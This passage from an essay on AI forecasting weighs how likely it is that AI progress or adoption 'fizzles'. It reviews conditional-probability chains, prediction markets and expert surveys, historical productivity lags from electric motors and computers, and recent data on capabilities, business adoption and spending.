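Other forecasters start from the specifics of AI. They list all the conditions that would have to be met, estimate the probability of each given the earlier ones, and multiply the probabilities. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) used ten conditions in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*. They defined transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all human tasks at or below the cost of human labour.

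| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers find the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI can learn new tasks quickly enough | 40% |
| Doing a person's work costs less than $25 an hour | 16% |
| Companies build cheap and capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity expands massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not prevent it | 70% |
| Delays caused by AI itself do not prevent it | 90% |
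| War does not prevent it | 70% |
| A pandemic does not prevent it | 90% |
| An economic depression does not prevent it | 95% |

The first five probabilities multiply to about 1 percent and the last five to 38 percent, so the overall estimate is 0.4 percent. Most of the individual figures look moderate, which makes the estimate seem more cautious than it is.

Small errors compound in a long chain of conditions. If ten conditions each have a 90 percent chance, the chance of all ten is about 35 percent. A forecaster who puts each at 80 percent gets about 11 percent. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage*, a forum post, explains that people find moderate probabilities reasonable, so a chain of slight underestimates can look convincing. Overestimates would compound too, but forecasters are often reluctant to write 98 percent, even for a condition nearly certain once the earlier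 ones hold.

It is also hard to work out what else would be different if the earlier conditions were met. If chip production had expanded massively, for example, less of it would probably depend on Taiwan, so a war there would do less damage. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders accepted that they might not have fully allowed for this in their figure for war.

A commenter on *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* raised a different objection, that strength in one area can compensate for weakness in another. The chance that five random numbers are all above average is 1 in 32, or 3 percent, but the chance that their sum is above average is 50 percent, because one high number can make up for several low ones. Much better algorithms could likewise make up for a shortage of chips. The reply was that the ten figures are conditional on one another. That makes the multiplication valid, but it does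 not show that all ten conditions are necessary.

The list also leaves out events that could speed AI up, such as an international race. If there were three such events, each with a 5 percent chance of being enough to bring transformative AGI by 2043, the total probability would rise from 0.4 percent to about 14 percent. At 1 percent each, it would still be about 3 percent.

The lowest figure in the chain, 16 percent for cost, now looks too low. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that computing for AI would have to become about 100,000 times more cost-effective. The price of a given level of performance has recently fallen at least fivefold a year, and at that pace a 100,000-fold drop would take a little over seven years. The trend may not last, and it describes tasks that AI can already do, but there is still a good deal of time before 2043.

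A long list of ways for AI to fail can make a fizzle seem too probable, just as a long list of requirements can make success seem too improbable. A fizzle needs only one sufficient cause, so a forecaster might list several and combine their probabilities. If five independent causes each have a 10 percent chance, the chance that at least one occurs is 41 percent. If the true chance of each is 5 percent, the combined chance is only 23 percent.

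### Is there a fair reference class for AI?

Critics can argue that nothing in the past is similar enough to AI for any of these base rates to apply. Governments paid for most AI research before the first winter, so a few officials could end it. Today companies pay for it, partly from sales to millions of customers. Unlike reactors, AI systems can help build their successors, and they already write much of the code developers use to do so. A technology that could do most kinds of mental work also has no close precedent. Even if the comparison is fair, two winters are a tiny sample, and Laplace's rule assumes the same risk in 1960 and 2026.

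Some of these differences make a fizzle more likely. Companies that depend on investors can lose funding quickly, and the next generation of models needs far more money than any AI project before 2012. Because of the differences, the old rate could be too high or too low by a large factor.

The usual reply is that a forecaster who refuses to choose a reference class still has a prior but hasn't stated it. Suppose someone says that only the evidence about AI matters, judges that evidence three times as likely if AI does not fizzle as if it does, and concludes that the chance of a fizzle is 5 percent. That requires a starting probability of about 14 percent. Starting from 50 percent, the same evidence would give 25 percent. Neither starting point is neutral, and the person should be able to say why one is better.

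Sceptics of AI can also rely on an unstated prior. In the Cold Takes blog post *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky discusses the common reaction that a claim as wild as transformative AI this century needs very good arguments. This reaction places the burden of proof on those making the claim, which amounts to giving it a low starting probability. Karnofsky considers the reaction reasonable at first but ultimately disagrees, because he thinks there are reasons to expect something so momentous this century even before looking at AI in detail.

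The reply is right that every forecaster needs a prior, but that does not show that any particular base rate deserves much trust. Because these reference classes are so weak, a forecaster does better to try several and report the range, as Davidson did. Strong evidence about AI should then be able to move the estimate far from its starting point.

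## What probabilities do forecasters give to a fizzle?

Forecasters on the two websites with direct questions about a fizzle give it about a 10 percent chance. In July 2025, Metaculus users gave 11.8 percent to AI-Fizzle, the outcome Aaronson and Barak described. Manifold's main market stood at 10 percent in December 2025. A second Manifold market, *Which AI future will we get?*, has ranged from 0.7 to 20 percent.

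Expert surveys have asked about slow progress or small effects, which are related to a fizzle but not the same. The main surveys come from the Forecasting Research Institute. *Introducing LEAP* and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) report on its regular panel of AI experts, and *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) reports on a separate survey of economists and others. The figures for slow progress in that separate survey are from a summary by the technology writer Wladawsky-Berger (2026).

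| Who | When | Number | Horizon | Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users | July 2025 | 230 | 2050 | "AI-Fizzle" | 11.8% |
| Manifold, main market | April 2025 | 73 | 2150 | "AI tech doesn't have a huge impact" | 10% |
| Manifold, main market | December 2025 | 77 | 2150 | Same wording | 10% |
| Manifold, second market | Various dates | 44–69 | 2150 | Same wording | 0.7–20% |
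| Economists | October 2025 to February 2026 | 69 | 2030 | Slow progress is the closest of three scenarios | 39% |
| AI experts | Same survey | 52 | 2030 | Same wording | 38% |
| Superforecasters | Same survey | 38 | 2030 | Same wording | 45% |
| General public | Same survey | 401 | 2030 | Same wording | 41% |
| Expert panel | Mid-2025 | over 300 | 2040 | Impact no greater than a "technology of the year", such as the VCR | 15% |
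| Expert panel | April to May 2026 | over 200 | 2040 | Impact smaller than a "technology of the century", such as electricity | 30% |
| Expert panel | April to May 2026 | over 200 | 2100 | Most panelists never agree that AGI exists | 20% |

The last two figures are what remains after subtracting the panel's published probabilities from 100 percent.

### How much the market prices mean

The Metaculus forecast probably changed little during 2025. In November Metaculus displayed only the three most probable worlds, which totaled 74 percent. That left 26 percent for a fizzle and human extinction combined, compared with 28.3 percent in July. Each had to be below the third-placed world's 19 percent, so the probability of a fizzle was between 7 and 19 percent. If a fizzle made up the same share of the combined figure as in July, its probability was about 11 percent.

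Manifold's users bet with play money. Between April and December 2025, total trading in the main market on this question rose by only 137 units, while the site offered each new user 1,000. The market's probability stayed at 10 percent mostly because hardly anyone was trading.

One person can move the price a long way in a market with so little money. Manifold showed a 20 percent chance of a fizzle when the second market had 51 traders, and 0.7 percent when it had 55. The trades in between totaled only 351 units, about a third of a new user's free balance.

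Traders would normally correct such a price because they could profit from it, but here they would have to wait until 2150. Suppose a bet on a fizzle costs 10 units and pays 100 if it wins. A trader who thinks the true probability is 20 percent can expect to double the stake in 125 years, a return of about 0.6 percent a year. A trader who is certain that AI will not fizzle can bet 90 units to get back 100, a return of less than 0.1 percent a year. The two markets cover nearly the same question, so anyone could buy a fizzle in the cheaper one and sell it in the other. One commenter suggested this trade and noted that the profit would come in 120 years.

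Traders can also make money by selling early if the price moves in their favor, which another commenter gave as the reason to bet at all. The price then depends partly on what traders expect other traders to think, and that can change without any news about AI.

It is also unclear how these markets will be resolved. The main market depends on moderators' opinions. The creator of the second market calls it as much an opinion poll as a prediction market and plans to use its price as a guide to the answer, which makes the bet partly circular. One trader asked whether a world war that stopped people from building superintelligence would count as a fizzle. It would if AI's effects then stayed small for decades, but a moderator could reasonably decide otherwise.

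Metaculus has more forecasters and an earlier date, so its figure is somewhat better evidence. But its users also have to judge which of five loosely described worlds has come about, and they will get no feedback for more than twenty years. All of these numbers are more like polls of people who enjoy forecasting than prices in a busy financial market.

### What the expert panel expects

The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives an 80 percent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. The institute defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

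The other 20 percent includes outcomes other than a fizzle. AI could transform medicine, software and education but still be worse than the best judges or negotiators. It would then fail the definition, which requires success in every occupation. AGI could also arrive in 2110, or most of the panel could refuse to accept that a system qualifies.

The 80 percent chance that AGI arrives before 2100 can also include a fizzle. If it does arrive by then, the median expert gives a 25 percent chance that it comes by 2039, 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065. Multiplying these by 80 percent gives rough overall chances of 20, 40 and 60 percent. That leaves about 20 percent for an arrival between 2065 and 2100, which could follow decades of disappointment. Even an early AGI could have little effect if laws or customers kept it out of most jobs.

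The institute also asked a question that comes closer to measuring a fizzle. Panelists compared AI's impact in 2040 with that of past technologies, using a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. In spring 2026, experts on average gave a 35 percent chance to level 8, 24 percent to level 9, 11 percent to level 10 and the remaining 30 percent to level 7 or below. Superforecasters gave similar answers, with 34.5 percent for level 7 or below.

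Thirty percent is probably too high for a fizzle, although an AI no more important than the credit card would certainly disappoint investors. In 2040 it may be too early to tell a fizzle from a slow rollout, as it was for electricity in 1900. Most experts who give weight to level 7 in 2040 may expect AI to be more important by 2060.

The panel has also become more optimistic. Among people who answered in both 2025 and 2026, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. The public's average barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25.

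### Slow progress by 2030

In the separate survey of economists, all four groups gave slow progress a 38 to 45 percent chance. Even in the slow scenario, by 2030 AI writes literature reviews as well as a good PhD student, handles half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person a day, and unloads dishwashers in some homes. Respondents chose the closest of three scenarios, so these figures cover a complete stall as well as progress a little faster than the slow scenario describes. They don't show how long slow progress would last.

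In another version of this question, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts on the regular panel what share of panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. They predicted 28 percent for slow progress and 23 percent for rapid progress. In 2025, these vote shares were wrongly reported as the probabilities of each scenario. They don't show how likely anyone thought each scenario was, because a panelist could be 95 percent sure that moderate progress would get the most votes and still expect 28 percent of colleagues to choose slow progress. The institute corrected its wording after readers pointed out the mistake.

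Economists gave a combined 61 percent to moderate and rapid progress, but their growth forecasts are modest. The median economist expects the American economy to grow by 2.5 percent a year. According to the abstract of the underlying working paper, also called *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, typical official and private forecasts are 2.0 percent for the medium run and 1.7 percent for the long run. Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* gives the median economist's growth rates for 2050 under each scenario:

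| Scenario for 2030 | Probability | Growth a year by 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 39% | 2.0% |
| Moderate | 47% | 2.8% |
| Rapid | 14% | 3.5% |

The weighted average is about 2.6 percent, close to the economists' overall forecast, so their answers are consistent. They expect capabilities to improve a lot but to affect growth slowly, partly because earlier technologies such as electricity took decades to raise productivity. AI experts expect 5.3 percent growth in the rapid scenario. Many economists would consider AI a success if growth reached 3.5 percent, but people who expected explosive growth might call that a fizzle.

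The expert panel's forecasts for METR's time horizon suggest a much sharper slowdown than its forecasts of impact do. In April 2026 the best system could complete 1.5-hour software tasks with an 80 percent success rate. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, a doubling about every seven months. Hobbs and colleagues report that the time horizon at a 50 percent success rate has doubled at the same pace in the past. But the median expert gave only an even chance of reaching eight hours by 2030.

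Going from 3.4 to 8 hours takes about 1.2 doublings. If that took until some time in 2030, each doubling would take two and a half to three years, and progress would be at least four times slower than before. Superforecasters expected 2028, while the public's median date was 2037, which implies a doubling time of more than seven years.

Taken literally, the experts' answers imply that AI capabilities will nearly stall from 2027. The experts may not have meant this, because the institute asked about the two dates separately. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, almost what the median expert had expected for the end of the year. The panel's earlier forecasts for programming scores were also too low.

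### Scenarios without odds, and dates for AGI

The OECD paper by Hobbs and colleagues gives no probabilities for its four scenarios, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates by 2030. The experts they consulted had little confidence in their predictions, and the paper concludes that the evidence cannot rule out any of the four. The International AI Safety Report 2026 also treats a slowdown, steady progress and acceleration as plausible, without giving odds. The OECD paper contributed to the safety report, according to OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*, so the two are not independent.

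Leaving out the odds is reasonable in documents meant to help governments prepare for several futures. But a reader can easily assume that four scenarios listed side by side are equally likely, and nothing in the OECD paper supports the 25 percent chance of a stall that this would imply.

Metaculus also collects forecasts of when AGI will arrive. Between late July and late October 2026, the median date for the first "general AI system" moved from October 2032 to 8 November 2030, almost two years earlier. The date for a "weakly general" system moved from August 2028 to September 2027. Forecasters still gave a 25 percent chance that general AI would arrive after October 2036.

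The Metaculus median is about twenty years earlier than the expert panel's, but part of the gap comes from their different definitions of general AI. On Metaculus, a system has to pass a list of tests, such as a long Turing test and assembling a model car from instructions. The panel's AGI has to beat excellent professionals in every office job, at a limited cost, and then convince a majority of experts. A system could pass the Metaculus tests years before it met the panel's definition.

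Forecasts of when AGI will arrive have been getting earlier for years. Hadshar reported that superforecasters in a 2022 tournament gave AGI by 2030 only about a 1 percent chance. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed forecasts from five groups of experts and found that all five had shortened their estimates, but that none seemed especially reliable. Forecasters who used to expect AGI too late can overcorrect, so this trend is weak evidence that the latest dates are right.

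### Named forecasters and what would prove them wrong

Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, argues that large language models will never lead to human-level intelligence. He left Meta in late 2025 to start a company that instead builds systems that learn how the physical world behaves. In January 2025 he predicted that by about 2030 nobody sensible would use the current type of language model as the central part of an AI system.

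LeCun therefore expects language models to stall and another method to replace them, in which case AI would not fizzle. If he is right about language models but no alternative works for decades, AI probably will fizzle, at least compared with what people expect now.

Gary Marcus, who announced in 2022 that deep learning was hitting a wall, has made a bet that is easier to check. He and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, agreed on ten tasks, including understanding a new film, writing a Pulitzer-quality book and turning any published mathematical proof into a form that a computer can verify. Marcus loses if AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027. In Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 forecasters gave him an 83 percent chance of winning early in the bet. He also predicted that no single system would manage more than four of the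 tasks by the end of 2025, which *2025 in AI predictions* graded as correct.

Marcus could win this bet even if AI has an enormous effect. A system that wrote perfect software but failed at novels, screenplays and Nobel-level discoveries would do at most seven of the ten tasks, and it would still transform the economy. The bet tests whether AI will soon have a wide range of human abilities, which is a different question from whether AI will fizzle.

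The blogger Scott Alexander makes this distinction in *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten. He estimates when AI will be able to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs, and gives a 25 percent chance by 2027, 50 percent by 2034 and 75 percent by 2045. He also estimates the "diffusion gap", the further delay until AI actually does half of those jobs. He gives a 25 percent chance that the gap is under three years and a 50 percent chance that it is under ten.

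If the two estimates are independent, there is a 25 percent chance of a slow rollout, in which the ability arrives by 2034 but AI then takes more than ten years to do half of the work. Alexander bases his ten-year median partly on personal computers, which took about twenty years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in them. AI has spread faster so far. He sees regulation as almost the only reason the rollout might take more than ten years.

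Alexander gives no probability for a fizzle. The nearest figure is the 25 percent chance he leaves for AGI arriving after 2045, partly to allow for his whole view of AI being wrong. He says AGI could also be delayed if progress is harder near the top of the human range, where there is less training data, or if AI needs a better way to learn on the job. A worldwide shortage of computing power around 2028 could also slow research more than he expects.

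Alexander's forecast is hard to prove wrong because he spreads it over such a wide range of dates. He expects no AGI by the end of 2027, and he gave a one-in-four chance of no AGI by 2045. His most likely scenario, with AGI in 2031 and more than half of jobs automated by the late 2030s, is easier to check. He says he mostly defers to the AI Futures Project, and to Eli Lifland in particular, so his dates add little independent evidence to theirs.

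In December 2024, Elon Musk put the probability that AI would exceed the combined intelligence of all humans by 2030 at about 100 percent. If AI fell short of that by 2030, the forecast would be refuted, although people would first have to agree on how to measure combined intelligence.

### Definitions, horizons and real disagreement

The probability of a fizzle can depend heavily on how it is defined. In 2025, the expert panel gave a 15 percent chance that AI's impact by 2040 would be no greater than the VCR's, and a 37 percent chance that it would be smaller than electricity's. The same people made both forecasts at the same time, so the change in threshold alone more than doubled the probability.

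The forecasts also cover different periods. Economists in the survey gave about 40 percent to slow progress by 2030, while Metaculus users gave 11.8 percent to a fizzle by 2050. These forecasts are compatible because slow progress before 2030 need not lead to a fizzle. If both forecasts were right and every fizzle began with slow progress before 2030, about three in ten slow periods would turn into a fizzle. The share would be lower if AI could also fizzle after rapid technical progress, for example because governments restricted it.

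The second Manifold market's price moved between 0.7 and 20 percent while its wording and horizon stayed the same, so most of that range is noise from a few small bets.

People also disagree when they answer the same question. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the total variation in the panel's forecasts came from differences between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. For example, the panel forecast what share of sales of newly approved American drugs in 2040 would come from drugs that AI discovered. The most optimistic quarter of experts expected at least 50 percent and the most pessimistic quarter at most 10 percent.

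Profession explains little of this. The institute compared economists, computer scientists, industry staff and policy specialists with one another, and found a statistically significant difference in only 32 of 408 comparisons, where chance alone would produce about 20.

Much of the disagreement seems to be about whether present methods can become reliable and general enough, and how quickly firms and institutions will adapt. LeCun and Marcus doubt that the methods can, while Alexander thinks they probably can within a decade or so. Many economists accept large technical gains but expect adaptation to be slow. A forecaster can be optimistic about one question and pessimistic about the other, which is one reason their date for AGI is a poor guide to the probability they would give to a fizzle.

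## How can a stall be told from a slow rollout?

Many economists expect AI to improve quickly but change the economy slowly. For years, that could look just like a fizzle. Electricity and computers each had little measurable effect on productivity for decades before raising it considerably.

### Electric motors and computers

Electric motors first drove factory machines in about 1884 (Devine 1983). At the turn of the century they still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories, and only 3 percent of homes had electric light, according to Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*. The motors' share passed 50 percent in 1919 and reached nearly 80 percent in 1929.

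Productivity took just as long to respond. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) describes a pause of about three decades in which American manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital grew by less than 1 percent a year. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5 percent a year.

Most of the delay came from the factory buildings. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts connected the shafts to the machines. At first, owners who bought electric motors used them to turn shorter shafts, each driving a group of machines, so the factory's layout changed little. The large gains came when every machine had its own motor. Owners could then build lighter, single-storey factories, arrange machines in the order of the work and stop one department without stopping the rest. But few owners could profit by replacing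 a steam-era factory that still worked.

Two other changes helped in the 1920s. Electricity from large power stations had become much cheaper after about 1914, and the end of mass immigration from Europe had made labour expensive. Hourly wages were 50 to 70 percent higher relative to prices than a decade earlier. The length of the delay therefore depended partly on events unrelated to electric motors.

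The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David (1990) pointed out in *The Dynamo and the Computer* that people in 1900 could have said the same of electric dynamos. American output per hour grew by about 1.5 percent a year from 1973 to 1995, by about 3 percent a year from 1995 to 2004, and more slowly after that.

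| Technology | Early commercial use | Productivity growth rises | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motors in factories | 1884 | after 1919 | 35 years |
| Microprocessors | 1971 | after 1995 | 24 years |
| IBM's personal computer | 1981 | after 1995 | 14 years |
| ChatGPT | 2022 | not yet clear | 4 years so far |

With the same delays, AI chatbots would start to affect productivity growth between 2036 and 2057. That doesn't make it likely that they will, because the table contains only technologies that eventually succeeded. A technology that was going to fail would also have had no effect on productivity growth after four years.

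### The productivity J-curve

Official statistics can also hide progress during a slow rollout. Suppose an insurer has 100 clerks who handle 100,000 claims a year, and ten of them spend a year reorganising the work around a new AI system. The insurer handles only 90,000 claims that year, so its measured productivity falls by 10 percent. The ten clerks have produced a better way of handling claims, but the statistics don't count it as output.

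The next year all 100 clerks go back to handling claims and process 110,000. Measured productivity rises by 22 percent, which overstates the improvement because part of the extra output is a return on the previous year's investment. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs above its starting point, roughly in the shape of a J.

In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2018), Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson built a model of this effect and applied it to American data on research, software and computer hardware. With the hidden investment included, productivity was 11.3 percent above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9 percent above it at the end of 2017. They found that the effects from AI were small at the time but growing.

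The correction is large, but most of the slowdown that followed the computer boom was real. The correction grew from 11.3 to 15.9 percent over 13 years, which adds only about 0.3 percentage points a year to growth. Growth in output per hour fell by about 1.5 points.

The J-curve is also easy to misuse to excuse a failure. If the new system had never worked, the insurer's productivity would have dipped in the same way and then only returned to its old level. Low productivity in the early years is therefore compatible with both success and failure, and other evidence is needed to tell them apart.

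### What each outcome would look like

Six signs could help tell a stall from a slow rollout, and they appear at different times. When nuclear power stalled, new orders collapsed more than a decade before the number of operating American reactors peaked, so orders were the earlier sign. For AI, a company's commitment to build a data centre is like a reactor order, and the number of firms already using AI is more like the number of operating reactors.

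| Sign | Timing | Continued progress with slow rollout | Capability stall | Deployment stall of the nuclear kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on tests not yet saturated | Leading | Keep rising | Level off | Rise until money for research runs short |
| Price of a fixed capability | Leading | Falls | Falls as rivals catch up | Rises, or falls while the full cost of using AI stays high |
| New investment commitments | Leading | Rise, with some dips | Fall once investors stop expecting better models | Fall sharply, with many cancellations |
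| Repeat use by early adopters | Leading | Deepens | Deepens slowly, then levels off | Levels off or falls |
| Spread to new firms | Lagging | Rises slowly for many years | Continues for years | Stops well short of expectations |
| Output per worker | Lagging | Flat for years, then rises | Small rise at most | Little change |

Lagging signs such as productivity and output can mislead. The electric share of factory power grew about tenfold between 1900 and 1919, doubling roughly every six years, while productivity hardly moved. Anyone who watched only productivity would have concluded that electrification had failed. Nuclear output was still growing fast in the early 1980s, so anyone who watched only output could have missed the stall.

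Some signs are also stronger evidence than others. Suppose that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has a 70 percent chance of rising by at least 14 points in a year if progress continues, and a 5 percent chance in a capability stall. Such a rise would favour continued progress over a stall by a likelihood ratio of 14. Now suppose that productivity growth has an 85 percent chance of staying below 2.5 percent if AI is spreading slowly, and a 95 percent chance if AI has stalled. A year of growth below 2.5 percent would favour a stall over slow spread by a ratio of only 1.1. These probabilities are invented, but any reasonable choice would give a large difference between the two ratios.

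Here are the latest readings, with the outcome that each one fits best:

| Sign | Latest reading | Best fit |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on tests not yet saturated | ECI rising by 14 to 16 points a year; best ARC-AGI-3 score up from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months | Continued progress |
| Price of a fixed capability | At least a fivefold fall a year in 2025 | Not a stall caused by rising prices |
| New investment commitments | Record share sale by Anthropic; smaller funding round at OpenAI | Unclear |
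| Repeat use by early adopters | Volume rising, spending almost flat from August to October 2026 | Slow rollout, or the start of a deployment stall |
| Spread to new firms | 17.3% of US firms in November 2025, 24.6% in early October 2026 | Slow rollout |
| Output per worker | Up 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026 | Any of the three |

### Capabilities

ECI scores show no sign of a capability stall. Epoch AI puts the recent trend at about 14 points a year. The best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or nearly 16 points a year.

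AI systems have improved much faster on ARC-AGI-3, a newer test from ARC Prize. It consists of small interactive environments whose rules the player has to discover, and people can solve all of them. The best AI system scored 0.5 percent when the test was released in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30 percent in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 percent in September.

Those figures come from ARC Prize's standard software for connecting a model to the test. With other software that included features OpenAI had designed to manage the model's context, Astra scored 99.9 percent on the same day. A large part of a test result can therefore come from the software around a model. Improvements to that software are still progress, since customers can use them, but they may not carry over to other tasks.

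In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam reads the results on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat. If he is right, general scores could keep rising at their usual pace without AI becoming much better at improving itself. His evidence comes from a single company's evaluations, and a test that gives credit only for finished tasks can stay flat while models complete more of the steps. But research tasks are more relevant than puzzles to whether AI can speed up its own development, so flat results on them are a better reason for doubt than disappointment with a particular product.

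### The number of firms using AI

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks roughly 200,000 businesses whether they used AI in the past two weeks. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of the results by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows that the share rose from 17.3 percent in mid-November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026.

Each business answers once every twelve weeks, so an average of six consecutive surveys covers the whole sample and is steadier than a single result. Average adoption was 17.9 percent in late January, 20.2 percent in mid-June and 23.3 percent in early October. Growth sped up from about 6 percentage points a year between January and June to 10 points a year between June and October, whereas it should slow in a deployment stall.

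Adoption is also much higher in large firms. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, Willison (2026) calculated that 40.7 percent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI by early October, up from around 30 percent in February.

The same survey had produced a false alarm a year earlier, in September 2025, when the investment firm Apollo published a chart in which adoption by large firms appeared to fall from about 14 to 12 percent over the summer. From November, the bureau broadened its question from AI used in "producing goods or services" to AI used in any business function. The old and new figures aren't comparable, so nobody can say whether the small decline would have continued, but adoption by large firms has risen steadily under the new wording.

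In October 2026, after an executive order renamed AI in government documents, the bureau changed the survey's wording again to ask about "Super Intelligence", with a note that this used to be called AI. International Business Times UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports that the share answering "do not know" rose from 9.6 to 13.9 percent, while the share answering "yes" fell from 24.6 to 24.2 percent.

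This dip in the overall share probably reflects more "do not know" answers rather than a fall in adoption. Among businesses that gave a definite answer, the share answering "yes" rose from 27.2 to 28.1 percent. The overall share was 25.0 percent in the next survey. It is unclear why more businesses answered "do not know", but any comparison across October 2026 needs to include those figures.

Other surveys give very different levels of AI adoption. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, weights firms by number of employees. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares surveys of firms with surveys of workers. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) draws on a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports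 a Goldman Sachs survey of people who had taken the bank's course for small-business owners.

| Source | Who or what it counts | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, around the end of 2025 | US firms | 18% |
| *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* | The same firms, weighted by employment | 32% |
| Allen | Individuals using generative AI for work, November 2025 | 41% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Firms in four countries | 69% |
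| The Tribune | Small firms from one training programme, August 2026 | 86% |

Much of the gap between the figures in this table comes from who was surveyed and what counted as use, so the table could support a claim that AI has hardly spread or that nearly everyone uses it. Only 15 percent of the firms in the Goldman Sachs survey had fully integrated AI into their core operations. Changes within one survey over time are more useful for spotting a stall than the level in any of them.

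Firms' plans could provide an earlier warning. TechInformed, a trade publication, describes a study by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis that compared firms' planned AI use with their actual use six months later. In 2023 firms expected adoption to grow by more than a quarter, but it grew by 14 percent. By late 2025 their forecasts were much more accurate. Just over 20 percent of firms expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21 percent did.

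More recently, businesses have adopted AI slightly faster than they planned. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that, in surveys up to early May, between 20 and 23 percent of businesses expected to be using AI within six months. The actual share had passed 24 percent by October. If the share of businesses expecting to use AI fell below the share already using it, that would be an early sign of a deployment stall.

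### Spending by firms that already use AI

The least encouraging evidence comes from Ramp, a company that provides payment cards and tracks its business customers' spending on AI. The share of these customers paying for AI rose from 46.6 percent in December 2025 (Ramp, 2026) to 56.8 percent in October 2026. After slow growth in August and September, Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* suggested that adoption might be at the top of the S-curve, the point where a product has reached most of its likely buyers. That judgement may have been premature, because growth picked up to a full percentage point in October.

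Their spending has slowed more clearly. Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026) reports that it grew by 42 percent in July but by only 1.5 percent over August and September combined. Ramp's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) found that AI spending rose by 1.65 percent in October, while the average price of a token fell by 21 percent.

If those two figures covered exactly the same purchases, customers would have used about 29 percent more tokens in October. So although spending is flat, customers are getting more AI for their money, which fits a rollout that is still going on.

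But it could become a problem for developers, who were counting on lower prices to increase use so much that total spending would rise, an effect economists call the Jevons paradox. At Ramp's customers, use has recently grown just fast enough to offset the fall in prices. If that continued for several years, developers might be unable to afford to build better models, even while AI kept spreading.

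Spending is also concentrated. Ramp reports that 1 percent of businesses provide 80 percent of OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue, and that most of those businesses are venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. The median firm spends $16.32 per employee a month, while the median firm in the top 1 percent spends $10,200. If a few hundred start-ups lost their funding, AI revenue could fall sharply while the number of firms using AI barely changed.

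Most of the money still goes on programming. Engineering teams accounted for 72 percent of the October spending that Ramp could assign to a department. Customer service's share grew from 0.8 percent in June to 13.3 percent in October, so a new use can spread quickly, at least among these firms. Ramp's customers aren't representative of American business, so these figures are better for spotting changes among early adopters than for describing the economy.

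*No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Kharazian, 2026) examines whether AI agents work without supervision. If agents ran around the clock, Sunday's share of weekly tokens would move towards one seventh, or 14.3 percent. Instead it fell from 9.8 percent in late 2025 to 6.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of ordinary card payments. Kharazian concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use.

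That conclusion seems right for total use, but the fall in the Sunday share may have another cause. Early users probably included many programmers who worked at weekends, and later users are more likely to work in ordinary offices. That change could lower the Sunday share even if agents were doing as much unsupervised work as before.

### Revenue and investment

Revenue at the two largest AI developers is still growing fast. Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to its share prospectus, as reported by Freedom Bunker. OpenAI expects $35 billion in 2026 and has told investors to expect $105 billion in 2027. It says its annualised revenue grew by more than 70 percent in the third quarter.

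This can be reconciled with the Ramp data. A 42 percent jump in July, followed by 1.5 percent growth over the next two months, amounts to 44 percent growth for the quarter. Two nearly flat months after such a large jump are weak evidence of a lasting slowdown.

About 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in that half-year came from metered use, for which customers pay by the token. They can stop paying the day they lose interest, rather than when a one-year subscription runs out. If customers are disappointed, Anthropic's revenue should therefore fall sooner than most software companies' revenue.

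Investors have become more selective. Around the time of Anthropic's record share sale in November, OpenAI was trying to raise $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after first planning $30 billion at $1.4 trillion. One company's difficulty raising money is weak evidence of trouble across the industry when its main rival has just raised far more. It would be more worrying if both struggled at once.

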